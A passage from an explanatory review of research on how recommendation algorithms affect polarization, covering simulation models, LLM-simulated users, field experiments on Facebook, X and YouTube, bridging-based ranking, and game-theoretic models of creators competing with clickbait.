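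Platforms also recommend people, under headings such as "People you may know". These recommendations change who is connected to whom, which can divide a population even if the software has no data on anyone's opinions. In *Link recommendation algorithms and dynamics of polarization in online social networks*, Santos, Lelkes and Levin (2021) modelled a recommender that favours pairs who already share many contacts. It produced networks prone to polarization, which the researchers attribute to "inadvertent echo chambers" that formed even though nobody in the model was trying to avoid disagreement.

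A recommender that suggests people based on shared contacts can cut groups off from each other. For example, a choir and a football club might be linked only by a friendship between Maya, who sings, and Tom, who plays. Nearly all shared contacts are within one group or the other, so nearly all suggestions are too. People have limited attention, so each new contact replaces an old one, and eventually Maya or Tom drops the other. No singer then shares a contact with any player, so the recommender no longer suggests contacts between the groups, and each group settles on its own opinion.

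Dantas Franco, Couto and colleagues (2026), in *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization*, set this mechanism beside the more familiar one, in which software matches people who agree. Santos is one of the co-authors. In their model, the chance that user i gains a link to user j is

ρ·H(i, j) + (1 − ρ)·S(i, j),

where H is higher the closer their opinions are, S is higher the more contacts they share, and ρ sets the balance. Setting ρ to 0 gives the rule from 2021. An exponent controls how sharply S favours shared contacts. If it is 1, a candidate with four shared contacts is about four times as likely to be chosen as a candidate with one; if it is 3, about 64 times. H has an exponent of its own. Users accept every suggestion and drop an existing contact at random. Their opinions then move under the average influence of their contacts,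 and fade towards neutral when nobody around them cares about the topic.

With random recommendations, this population always ends up agreeing, so any lasting split must come from the recommender. Matching people by opinion or by shared contacts caused splits once the exponents were high enough. Matching by opinion produced two disconnected halves of about equal size, while matching by shared contacts produced one large majority and many small opposing groups. *How Recommendation Algorithms Shape Social Networks* (2026) reports a similar pattern from a different model, in which people linked either to anyone who agreed with them or only to friends of friends who did. The friend-of-a-friend rule left the population more polarized and broke the network into many pieces.

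Dantas Franco and colleagues also found that when the recommender matched people strongly by opinion, adding a weak preference for shared contacts kept the network from splitting and let both sides coexist with less extreme views. This worked best when the recommender gave opinion somewhat more than half of the weight.

When everyone in this model agrees, they settle on one of the two extreme positions, each equally likely. A designer who looked only at the spread of opinions would rate this outcome as perfect, even though everyone's opinion is extreme.

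Perra and Rocha (2019), in *Modelling opinion dynamics in the age of algorithmic personalisation*, found that filtering could worsen polarization, but that how social ties were organised at the start was also a key factor. Where those ties were not correlated, compact blocs of opinion did not form easily.

### Steady polls, changing people

Suppose a town is split 50–50 over a new bypass. Over the next year, half the supporters become opponents and half the opponents become supporters. A poll at the end still shows a 50–50 split, although half the town has changed its mind.

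Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan (2023), in *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics*, worked out when a recommender can have this effect. They distinguish microscopic effects, on individuals, from macroscopic effects, on the distribution of opinion in the population. In their model users don't talk to one another. Each user's next opinion is a weighted average of three things:

next opinion = α · initial opinion + β · current opinion + (1 − α − β) · recommended item

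The recommender observes only a reward, not the user's opinion, and the reward is larger when the recommended item is closer to that opinion. It repeats whichever item has produced the most reward so far and tries a new one at fixed intervals.

In the simplest case, the recommender keeps showing each user the first item it picked at random. The user's opinion then settles at w · initial opinion + (1 − w) · item, where w = α/(1 − β). If α is 0, people have no lasting attachment to their initial opinions, and each person ends up at the position of their item. If the items are also distributed exactly as the population's opinions are, the overall distribution of opinion stays the same, but the average squared change in a person's opinion is 2σ², where σ² is the variance of opinion. This equals the average squared difference between the opinions of two randomly chosen people.

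Attachment to the starting point weakens the effect. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.7, w is 1/3. If opinions follow a bell curve, the curve narrows by about 25%, which a good survey would detect. The typical individual change (the square root of the average squared change) is still 0.94 standard deviations.

These calculations assume a recommender that doesn't learn, unlike a personalised feed, so Lanzetti and colleagues also simulated recommenders that explore and learn. For small α, individual opinions again changed most where the distribution changed least, but this mismatch faded as α grew. In another simulation, most of the recommended items came from two opposed camps, yet opinions ended close to a single bell curve. The shape of public opinion can thus be a poor guide to what a recommender has shown people. Interviewing the same people repeatedly would reveal how their opinions changed, but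 not whether recommendations caused the changes.

### Simulated users who read and write

Equations that represent opinions as numbers leave out whether a post is rude, funny or persuasive. Some researchers therefore replace the equations with language models that simulate users reading posts and deciding how to respond.

In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) built a small platform with 500 such users, whose ages, incomes, politics and interests came from an American election survey. At each of 10,000 steps, one user could write about a news story, repost something or follow someone. Each user's feed held five posts from accounts they followed and five popular posts from other accounts. Larooij and Törnberg ran each version of the platform five times, mainly with the model GPT-4o-mini.

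The platform soon developed three familiar problems. Based on the study's index of political separation, about 92% of ties between users with a party affiliation were within the same party. The most-followed 10% of users had 75–80% of all followers. Strong partisans also attracted slightly more followers (correlation 0.11) and reposts (0.09). Larooij and Törnberg then tested six remedies, in a stronger form than a real platform would be likely to adopt.

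| Change to the platform | Inequality of attention | Separation by party | Advantage of strong partisans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show posts from accounts the user doesn't follow in order of time | Fell sharply | Not reduced | Grew |
| Favour posts with few reposts | Fell moderately | No measurable change | No measurable change |
| Favour posts from the other party | Little change | Little change | Little change |
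| Favour posts that show empathy and reasoning | Rose slightly | Fell modestly | Fell substantially |
| Hide follower and repost counts | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Hide user biographies | Rose slightly | Little change | Little change |

The chronological feed reduced inequality the most. The Gini coefficient for followers fell from 0.83 to 0.51, and the most popular account's average follower count fell from 203 to 56. Posts no longer gained visibility by being popular, which broke the feedback loop. But the link between extreme partisanship and influence became stronger. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that extreme posts may stand out more when the posts around them are neutral, but they did not test this explanation. They also warn that chronological feeds tend to reduce engagement on real platforms, which would make companies reluctant to adopt them.

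Bridging, which favours posts that show empathy and reasoning, was the only remedy that clearly reduced the partisans' advantage. It also lowered the share of ties within a party to about 87%, but it concentrated attention on a small set of high-scoring posts. When the platform showed more posts from the other party, users still engaged mainly with their own side. Hiding the counts made users follow and repost more readily but didn't change whom they preferred.

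Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems may lie in the architecture of social media, because they appeared without any recommendation algorithm. But half of every feed on their platform consisted of popular posts from accounts the user did not follow, so "without any recommendation algorithm" doesn't quite describe it. Their test of a chronological feed is more informative. Users still separated by party, so popularity ranking was not needed to produce that problem, but inequality fell a great deal, which suggests the ranking had caused much of it. The study measured who followed and reposted whom, not whether anyone changed their mind. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) uses the same method to compare several remedies before trying them on people.

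Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues (2026), in *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks*, did track opinions. Their 100 simulated users discussed remote work, with views running from −1 to +1. At each of 200 steps, one user wrote a post, and a language model decided how each recipient's view changed. The study compared two ways of applying a recommendation:

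- Edge Recommendation (ER) adds permanent connections to the network before the discussion starts. The main experiments added 200 to a network of about 250.
- Content-Exposure Recommendation (CR) leaves the network alone and shows each post to some users who are not connected to its author, four of them in the main experiments.

The researchers tested each mechanism with two ways of choosing people, one based on shared contacts and the other on a combination of closeness in the network and similarity of opinion.

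Without recommendations, the variance of opinion ended at 0.64, out of a maximum of 1. All four combinations raised it, by between 0.05 (ER with shared contacts) and 0.12 (CR with the combined measure). Opinions also ended further from neutral, at an average distance of at least 0.90, compared with 0.80 without recommendations. Opinions followed similar paths under ER and CR, so in this simulation it made little difference whether the platform changed people's connections or only the audience for each post.

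Some of the increase occurred because recommendations delivered more posts. When the researchers stopped each run once it had delivered as many posts as the baseline, the gaps in variance narrowed to between 0.04 and 0.08. More recommendations generally sped up polarization, but very large numbers sometimes left opinion less divided than moderate numbers did. The researchers suggest this happened because posts had begun to reach people who disagreed.

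### How people react to opposing views

A recommender can have opposite effects depending on whether disagreement attracts people, repels them or leaves them unmoved. If views more than 0.2 away repel people, the person at 0.5 still moves toward someone at 0.55 but moves away from someone at 0.75. With no bias, half of their meetings are with the person at 0.75, compared with one in 26 at γ = 2. The recommender that kept people apart in the original model here prevents most of the meetings that would drive them further apart.

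*Should we burst our filter bubbles?*, a commentary from the Institute for Advanced Study in Toulouse, argues that schemes that pair political opponents might increase the divisions they are meant to heal. Sîrbu and colleagues accept that adding negative reactions to their model could make the bias favour consensus.

Polarization can also arise without repulsion. *Differentiation without Distancing* (2013) describes a model in which people exchange arguments. If one supporter of the bypass cares about noise and another about road safety, each has two reasons after they talk, and both support it more strongly. Under averaging, two people at 0.7 would stay at 0.7. If people mostly influence one another by exchanging arguments, a recommender that brings like-minded people together creates new disagreement between the camps.

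People in real populations may respond differently to contact with the other side. Santos and colleagues simulated a population in which some users moved towards the other side after contact and others moved away. In this simulation, connecting people who shared few contacts moderated opinion overall. According to a review of earlier models in *Control over Recommendation Algorithms in Heterogeneous Modular Systems with Dynamic Opinions* (2026), Mäs and Bischofberger found that whether personalisation increased polarization depended largely on the model of opinion they used.

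Some of the results depend less than others on how people are assumed to respond to differing opinions. Sîrbu and colleagues still found a slowdown when people listened to everyone, however distant their opinions (ε = 1), and they expect one in many other models where contact brings people closer. This result would not carry over to a population where contact mostly pushes people apart. The hidden individual changes in Lanzetti and colleagues' model depend on users drifting towards whatever they are shown. Users who ignored items far from their own opinions would probably move less.

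Language models also contain assumptions about how people react, but these are harder to see because they are inside the model. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues measured them for three language models. Simulated users were most likely to change their view when it differed from the author's by 0.4 to 0.6, and much less likely when the two views were at opposite ends of the scale. This resembles the confidence threshold, but with a gradual cutoff. But after a post from the opposing side, simulated users moved further towards their own side in 27% to 40% of cases, depending on the language model.

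Tone also mattered. The researchers took a post in favour of remote work and added a sentence dismissing anyone who disagreed, which cut opponents' average movement towards the author's view from 0.23 to 0.06. A recommender can therefore have quite different effects when it shows the same people the same opinion in a different tone, and equations that represent a post by a single number cannot capture this. This result does not show how closely the simulated reactions match those of people.

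Among real users, the evidence for the personalization-polarization hypothesis is strongest for its first step, the effect of recommendations on what people see. *Consensus or conflict?* (2026), a review of research on recommender systems and polarization, found the most direct support for this effect, less for feedback loops, and the least for effects on attitudes. In experiments on YouTube, *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025) found little change in polarization over short periods.

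## What experiments with real users have found

Simulations show only what recommendations could do to people, so researchers also run experiments to measure their actual effects. They change the feeds of some randomly chosen users, leave other users' feeds alone, and compare the two groups afterwards. Several teams have done this with thousands of people, at first with a platform's cooperation and later without it.

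Many of these experiments use a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate a party's supporters from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). The gap between their ratings of the two parties' supporters measures affective polarization. Researchers also report effects in standard deviations (s.d.), which measure how widely people's responses vary. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 degrees, for example, an effect of 0.1 s.d. is 2.5 degrees.

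### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Meta worked with academics on a set of experiments around the 2020 US presidential election. In one of them, Guess and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the ranked one. According to *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), the change greatly altered the political content people saw and made them use the platforms less, but it had no detectable effect on their polarization or political attitudes.

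As part of the same project, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) tested the filter bubble more directly in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*. They first found that the median American user got 50.4% of their Facebook content from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics and 14.7% from the other side. About one user in five got more than three quarters from like-minded sources.

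For three months from 24 September 2020, Facebook ranked posts from like-minded sources lower in the feeds of a randomly chosen subset of 23,377 volunteers. These sources supplied 36.2% of what the treated users saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group. More of the replacement content came from politically neutral sources than from sources on the other side. Treated users also saw less uncivil language and less content from sources that repeatedly posted misinformation, but they became more likely to react to the like-minded posts they still saw.

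There was no detectable change in any of the eight measures of attitudes, which included affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. The estimates were precise enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more in either direction. Meta researchers took part, but the academics had final say over the analysis plan, and Meta could not block publication.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

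Switching off an algorithmic feed will not reveal any lasting effects it has had on users, who may have used it for years. Gauthier and colleagues therefore tested the effects of switching the feed on as well as off on X, where users in 2023 could choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. They paid American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks that summer, and 4,965 people completed the study. Roughly three quarters of them had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand.

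The table shows the effect of switching feeds rather than staying on the same one. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 s.d. (0.03 to 0.25) | −0.06 s.d. (−0.12 to 0.01) |
| Conservative views on policy and current news | +0.12 s.d. (0.04 to 0.21) | No detectable change |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | No detectable change | No detectable change |
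| Following conservative activists | +0.18 s.d. (0.05 to 0.32) | No detectable change |

Among people who started on the chronological feed, 25.2% of those who were switched to the algorithmic feed said the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. The algorithm also made people 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively (interval 1.8 to 13.0). Republicans and independents seemed to account for most of the change in opinion, though the sample was too small to test this reliably.

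Differences between the posts on the two feeds may explain why opinion moved in that direction. Conservative posts were about 20% more likely to appear on the algorithmic feed than on the chronological one, and liberal posts were 3% more likely. Posts from news organisations were 58% less likely to appear on the algorithmic feed.

The accounts people followed help explain the asymmetry. Participants who switched to the algorithm began to follow more conservative activists. A chronological feed depends on whom a person follows, and at the end of the study it would have shown these participants 60% more posts by conservative accounts than it would have shown people who had stayed off the algorithm. Switching the algorithm off did not make people unfollow anyone, so they still saw much of what it had introduced them to.

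Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this also explains why Guess and co-workers found no political effect. It may be part of the reason, but it cannot explain the result from Nyhan and colleagues, whose experiment demoted posts from friends and pages that people had chosen to follow. The asymmetry on X may also arise because people who start on a chronological feed have chosen not to use the default, and may react differently to what an algorithm shows them. Adjusting for age, education and other recorded characteristics did not remove the asymmetry, but unrecorded ones, such as a wish for control, could still contribute.

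### What engagement ranking selects

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, asked whether people wanted the posts they were shown. In February 2023 they collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 Twitter users: the first ten from the user's ranked feed and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. Each user rated both sets, mixed together in random order. The researchers audited what the ranking selected and did not change anyone's feed.

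The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones (by 0.47 standard deviations, s.d.) and more hostility towards political opponents (0.24 s.d.). They left readers feeling worse about the other side (0.17 s.d.) and slightly better about their own (0.08 s.d.). Readers rated the ranked tweets as a whole slightly more worth seeing (0.06 s.d.), but rated the ranked political tweets less worth seeing (0.18 s.d.).

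*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, another study of X's feed, found that the algorithm amplified posts that conflicted with many users' values, particularly those of Democrats. The researchers suggest that Democrats reply to such posts to argue with them, and that the algorithm counts the replies as engagement and shows Democrats more such posts. They have not yet tested this explanation causally.

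Ranking by what people say they want also has a drawback, since it can remove posts from the other political side. Milli and colleagues re-ranked about twenty tweets for each user by whether the user wanted to see more like them. The top ten contained less anger and partisan hostility than the tweets chosen by the engagement ranking, but mostly because fewer came from the other side. Attacks on the user's opponents were about as common as before. They also tried breaking ties in favour of tweets without such attacks, which greatly reduced hostility and did not increase the share of tweets from the user's own side.

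### Moving hostile posts up or down

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed a single kind of content, whereas switching from a ranked feed to a chronological one changes many things at once. They recruited X users who identified as Democrats or Republicans and had some politics in their feeds, and asked them to install a browser extension that could reorder posts as the page loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

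The study ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, with no changes to feeds during the first three. It consisted of two experiments, each with its own control group. One, with 727 people, moved hostile posts far down the treated group's feeds. The other, with 529 people, added hostile posts that agreed with the user's politics.

| Outcome | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
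| Warmth towards the other party, asked in the feed | +3.2 degrees (1.2 to 5.3) | −2.6 degrees (−4.5 to −0.6) |
| Warmth towards the other party, the day after | +2.1 degrees (0.2 to 4.1) | −2.5 degrees (−4.8 to −0.2) |
| Anger, asked in the feed (0–100) | −5.1 points (−7.7 to −2.4) | +5.1 points (2.1 to 8.2) |

The changes in anger and sadness appeared only in surveys placed inside the feed. When the researchers surveyed people after the experiment about how often they had felt these emotions, they found no significant difference. They also found none in time spent on X, likes or reposts, though they note that a larger study might detect small changes.

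Northeastern University, where one of the researchers works, reports that the version published in *Science* in 2025 found shifts of about two points in each direction. Their similar size is a little puzzling, because one treatment removed nearly all hostile posts and the other added about a quarter more. Perhaps the first few hostile posts cause most of the harm. But the confidence intervals are wide enough that the true effects could differ quite a bit in size, so the experiment provides little evidence about how the effect grows with exposure.

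### Slanted video recommendations

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* describes four studies with a total of 8,883 participants, run on a site built to resemble YouTube. In three of the studies, people watched an opening video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose up to four more, each from a list of four. A "slanted" recommender offered three videos that agreed with the video just watched and one that disagreed. A "balanced" recommender offered two of each. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average.

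The slanted lists raised the liberal share of the videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered it among conservatives by 12. Their effect on opinion was much weaker. Each study could reliably detect a shift of 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and most comparisons showed none. The two exceptions were both in a study of the minimum wage, where the slanted lists moved conservatives 0.03, and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05, to the right. In the fourth study, where participants watched a fixed sequence, videos that grew steadily more extreme did not substantially change attitudes either.

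A single 23-minute session was long enough to change some minds. The choice of opening video moved moderates' opinions, sometimes by two or three times the smallest recommender effect the studies could detect. A better objection to these results than the short sessions is that the two recommenders were not very different, because only one video in four changed sides. The researchers say they cannot rule out effects from long exposure or on small, susceptible groups.

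### Tests of bridging-based ranking

Bridging-based ranking favours posts that appeal to groups who usually disagree. If Democrats rate one post 5 out of 5 and Republicans rate it 1, while both rate another post 3, both posts average 3. A bridging score can instead use the lower of the two groups' ratings, so the second post ranks higher, with a score of 3 against 1. X's Community Notes, which adds users' corrections to posts, and Polis, a tool for public consultation, both work on this principle. Meta has used a similar signal to rank comments.

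In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) report the longest of these experiments, which tested bridging alongside other ideas. They invited researchers to propose ranking algorithms, chose three entries with the help of expert judges and added two of their own. They then randomly assigned each of 9,386 Americans to one of the five algorithms or to none. A browser extension applied the algorithms to participants' Facebook, Reddit and X feeds from September 2024 to February 2025.

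| Algorithm | What it did to the feed | Effect on affective polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments whose wording showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and lowered insults and moral outrage | −0.042 s.d. |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that average Republicans and Democrats were both predicted to value | Not significant |
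| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that contradict stereotypes of each party | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted news from 95 credible outlets of varied politics, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 s.d. |

All five estimates pointed towards less polarization. The pooled estimate was a reduction of 0.027 standard deviations, including a fall of about 1.5 degrees in the gap between people's ratings of the two parties. People became warmer towards the other side and cooler towards their own. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. Stray and colleagues found no effect on support for political violence, empathy with the other side, well-being or knowledge of the news, even among people whose feeds contained extra news.

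The pooled effect on polarization passed the usual 5% test of statistical significance, but the researchers had planned ten main outcomes. If none of the outcomes had really changed and they were independent, there would be about a 40% chance of at least one passing that test. Both the matching direction of all five estimates and the earlier result from Piccardi and colleagues make a fluke less likely.

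The evidence for bridging itself is weaker than the pooled result suggests. Diverse Approval, the closest match to the definition above, did not have a significant effect. It relied on a language model's predictions of what each party would like, which the researchers had not systematically checked. Upranking constructive language had a significant effect only in the version that also downranked toxic posts. But the two versions' effects did not differ significantly, so this doesn't show that downranking strengthened the effect.

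The commercial results were mixed. The algorithms cut daily use of Facebook by 0.37 minutes and of Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but raised use of X by 0.32 minutes. Although the algorithms appear to have made people a little less hostile, participants reported slightly worse experiences overall (0.038 s.d.), mostly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes.

Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, only 9,386 kept it for at least a week and 3,739 answered the final survey. Dropout rates were similar across the groups, which helps keep the comparison between them fair, but the people who stayed may not be typical. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, while most social media use happens on phones.

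### What changes, and how soon

The experiments differ in how long they waited before asking people about the parties.

| Experiment | When people gave their answers | Effect on feelings about the parties |
|---|---|---|
| Milli and colleagues | After reading each tweet | 0.17 s.d. worse towards the other side |
| Piccardi and colleagues | The day after a week of changes | About 2 degrees towards the other side, in either direction |
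| Gauthier and colleagues | After about seven weeks | None detected |
| Nyhan and colleagues | After six weeks to three months | None detected |
| Stray and colleagues | Up to about four months after the changes began | 1.5 degrees off the gap between the parties |

Changes in ranking reliably alter what people see. People's emotions change within a session, and the effect seems to fade quickly. The X experiment shows that people can start following different accounts and shift their views on current events within seven weeks. None of these experiments detectably changed which party people supported. The University of St.Gallen's summary of the X study suggests that political identities may take much longer to change than opinions on current issues.

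Affective polarization changed when researchers demoted hostile posts or added news, but not when they replaced a ranked feed with a chronological one. A chronological feed removes some divisive posts but also changes many other things, which may weaken any effect.

The positive and null results conflict less than they seem to. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, but the pooled effect that Stray and colleagues found is less than a quarter of that. An effect that small could have gone undetected on Facebook in 2020. This comparison is approximate because the two teams did not measure polarization in exactly the same way.

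### Two readings of the small effects

Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5-degree reduction with the rise in affective polarization in the United States, which has averaged about 0.6 degrees a year for four decades. By that measure, their algorithms undid roughly two and a half years of the increase. The same result sounds less impressive as 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Researchers disagree about what to conclude about recommender systems from such results.

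On one reading, the effects are small because feeds have little influence on political attitudes. Political posts and news each made up about 7% of what the median Facebook user saw in 2020, and people also hear about politics from their families, television and other sources. In experiments on Meta's platforms, researchers detected no change in polarization when they demoted like-minded sources, removed reshared posts, removed political advertisements or restored chronological order. If this reading is right, longer experiments should keep finding effects of a degree or two, and changing everyone's feed should affect each person about as much as changing a few people's feeds affects those few.

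The other reading is that these experiments cannot detect the effects people worry about most. They last for weeks or months, whereas most participants have used ranked feeds for years. They also change the feeds of scattered individuals, whose friends, favourite creators and politicians behave as before. If this reading is right, effects should grow with time, switching an algorithm on should have a larger effect than switching it off, and changing a whole platform should have a larger effect than tests on individuals suggest.

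The X experiment fits the prediction about switching on and off, though there are doubts about who had chosen the chronological feed. There is less support for the prediction that effects grow over time. Stray and colleagues found no larger effect after several months than Piccardi and colleagues found after a week, although the algorithms did different things and the teams used different measures. Drawing on industry experience, Stray and colleagues argue that users adjust to a new algorithm within about three months, so their results probably show the algorithm's settled effect on individuals. If so, running the same test for longer would add little.

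They nevertheless expect a bigger effect if a platform adopted such an algorithm for everyone. Less polarized users would share fewer divisive posts with their friends, and creators would have a reason to write differently. Neither could happen much in their experiment, because 9,386 people are a negligible part of any creator's audience. This is a forecast, and creators might instead learn to imitate whatever language the algorithm classifies as constructive.

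Milli and colleagues point out that creators' responses to engagement ranking may also affect the chronological feeds used for comparison. Suppose, with invented figures, that creators have responded to engagement ranking by making all their posts 10 points angrier, and that the ranking also selects posts 2 points angrier than those in a chronological feed. Someone who moves to a chronological feed avoids the 2 points but still sees posts that are 10 points angrier than they would otherwise have been. The experiment would record an effect of 2 when the full effect is 12. To measure the rest, researchers would have to change the ranking for a whole group or market and give creators time to respond.

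## How competition for attention changes what is produced

A ranking rule reorders existing posts. Over months, it also affects which posts people write, because creators notice what gets exposure and make more of it. Experiments that change only a few users' feeds can hardly detect this response. Researchers have studied it mainly with game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each person's best choice depends on what others choose. More recently, they have used language models to simulate creators.

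### A game between two creators

Two creators, A and B, compete for 100 readers, each worth 1 to the creator who wins them. If both publish plain posts, they get 50 readers each. A sensational post costs an extra 10 to make and wins 70 readers against a plain one. If both posts are sensational, the readers split evenly again, and each creator is left with 50 − 10 = 40. The table gives A's payoff first, then B's.

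| | B publishes a plain post | B publishes a sensational post |
|---|---|---|
| A publishes a plain post | 50, 50 | 30, 60 |
| A publishes a sensational post | 60, 30 | 40, 40 |

If B's post is plain, A gets 60 by being sensational and 50 by staying plain. If B's post is sensational, A gets 40 by being sensational too and 30 by staying plain. Being sensational is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. They therefore end up with 40 each, although they would have had 50 each if both had stayed plain. Game theorists call this outcome a Nash equilibrium, because neither creator can gain by switching alone.

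The platform's ranking rule helps to determine how many readers a sensational post gets when it competes with a plain one. If new weights cut that number from 70 to 58, a creator earns 48 by going sensational against a plain rival, which is less than the 50 from staying plain, and 42 by staying plain against a sensational rival, which is more than the 40 from going sensational too. Both creators therefore go back to plain posts. The tipping point is 60, so a drop from 62 readers to 58 would be enough to switch both creators from sensational posts to plain ones. An experiment that tried the new weights on a few users would show only that sensational posts got four fewer readers in a hundred.

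### When creators specialise and when they converge

Real creators choose a subject as well as a style. Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt (2022), in *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems*, asked when competition leads them to make different kinds of content and when they all make the same kind. In their model, a list of numbers describes each user's tastes, such as how much they like comedy and drama, and a matching list describes each item. An item's value to a user is the sum of the products of the matching numbers. The platform shows every user the item with the highest value for them, and a creator who makes item p earns

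profit = number of users who see p − ‖p‖^β

The magnitude of the item's list, ‖p‖, represents its quality, and the proportions within the list represent its genre. The exponent β, which is at least 1, sets how steeply costs rise with quality.

Suppose one user likes only comedy and another likes only drama. A pure comedy of quality 1 costs 1 to produce, as does a pure drama, so making both costs 2. A comedy-drama that is worth as much to each user must score 1 on both dimensions, so its vector length is √2 and it costs 2^(β/2). With β = 1, it costs 1.41, less than the pair. With β = 4, it costs 4, twice as much as the pair. The costs are equal at β = 2, which is also the boundary in the theorem. When β is 2 or less, there is an equilibrium in which all creators make the same mixture, but when β is above 2, creators specialise.

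For two equally large groups of users, with length measured in the usual geometric way, the boundary is

β* = 2 / (1 − cos θ),

where θ is the angle between the two groups' tastes. It is 2 when the groups have nothing in common (90°), 4 at 60° and about 15 at 30°. Groups with similar tastes therefore tend to get a single genre unless costs rise extremely steeply.

The full theorem covers any number of users. For each item that costs no more than 1, it raises the item's value to each user to the power β and multiplies the results. Creators can converge on one genre exactly when no average of several items' lists of powered values has a larger product than the best single item. In the example above, the best single item mixing comedy and drama gives 2^(−β), while averaging the lists for a pure comedy and a pure drama gives ½ × ½ = ¼, which is larger once β passes 2.

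This condition does not depend on the number of creators, so adding competitors would not by itself bring more variety. Specialising in different genres helps creators because each faces less competition and can make a profit. When they all make one genre, competition drives their profits to zero.

These are theorems about an idealised market, and Jagadeesan and colleagues did not measure what happens on any platform. They illustrate the results with film ratings but assume the cost curves. In the model, the platform knows everyone's tastes perfectly and all creators face the same costs. *Content Creation with Spillovers* (2026) treats costs differently by considering AI writing tools that draw on existing work, so that one creator's effort makes another's content cheaper or better.

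### Clickbait against quality

In that model, the only way to win a given user is to make something the user values more. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, add a cheaper way. Creators choose an amount of quality, q, and an amount of "gaming tricks", g, such as a sensational headline. In the simplest version of the model:

- user's benefit = q − g/t + α
- engagement = q + g
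- creator's cost = q + γg

The user's tolerance for tricks is t, and the benefit of an item made with no effort is α. The cost of tricks relative to quality is γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1. The user would refuse any item with a benefit below zero. From the remaining items, the platform shows the one with the highest engagement, and that item's creator receives 1.

Suppose that all users are alike, tricks take no effort (γ = 0), and both t and α equal 1. A creator who invests nothing in quality can add 1 unit of tricks before users refuse the item, and one who invests 0.5 can add 1.5. A creator who adds less than this limit loses exposure to a rival who reaches it, so competition pushes every user's benefit down to 0. If the platform instead picks at random among the acceptable items, neither quality nor tricks bring extra exposure, so creators invest in neither and each user gets a benefit of 1.

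Whenever all users are alike and α is positive, engagement ranking leaves them worse off than random recommendation once creators have adapted to each rule. If α is zero or negative, users gain nothing under either rule. With two kinds of user, either rule can be better for users. In a related model of video watching, Immorlica and colleagues constructed cases where engagement ranking was better and cases where it was worse. The first relied on the two kinds having fairly similar tolerance for tricks, and the second on a wide gap in tolerance.

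Another consequence is that better content tends to contain more clickbait, because people tolerate more tricks in it before they refuse it. The researchers looked for this pattern in the Twitter survey by Milli and colleagues, using likes as a measure of quality and the apparent anger of the tweet's author as a measure of tricks. The correlation was positive but weak, at 0.13 in the ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. Likes are a doubtful measure of quality, since anger may itself attract them.

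More surprisingly, when all users are alike, making tricks harder to produce lowers the average quality of what they consume. Creators still need tricks to compete, so they put more effort into them and less into quality. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that platforms might therefore improve quality by publishing their ranking rules, so that creators need less effort to work out how to game them. But their measure of quality leaves out the harm from tricks, so the result is a weak argument for transparency if the aim is to make users better off. In the example above, tricks take no effort and users still end up with a benefit of 0, however good the content is.

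Ranking by engagement can produce less engagement than ranking by quality. In the model, this happens in some cases where users differ widely in their tolerance for clickbait, because a creator can expect to attract only a small group and so invests little. Platforms can't observe quality directly, though they could ask users about it. The model assumes that people can judge an item before they consume it, whereas real clickbait often works because they can't.

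### Creators who leave

Creators can also stop producing. *Recommender Ecosystems* (Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz, 2024) describes a platform with eight users and two creators. Five users prefer the first creator and three prefer the second, and a creator who attracts fewer than four users in a given period leaves. If the recommender gives everyone their best match, the second creator gets three users and quits, leaving those three with only the first creator. But one of the first creator's five users has almost no preference between the two. If the recommender sends that user to the second creator, both creators have four users and both stay.

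A hypothetical example illustrates the size of the trade-off. Four users value the first creator's work at 10. The nearly indifferent user values it at 6 and the second creator's at 5. The other three value the first creator's work at 2 and the second's at 9.

| Policy | Total value in the first period | Total value in each later period |
|---|---|---|
| Give everyone today's best match | 73 | 52 |
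| Send the indifferent user to the second creator | 72 | 72 |

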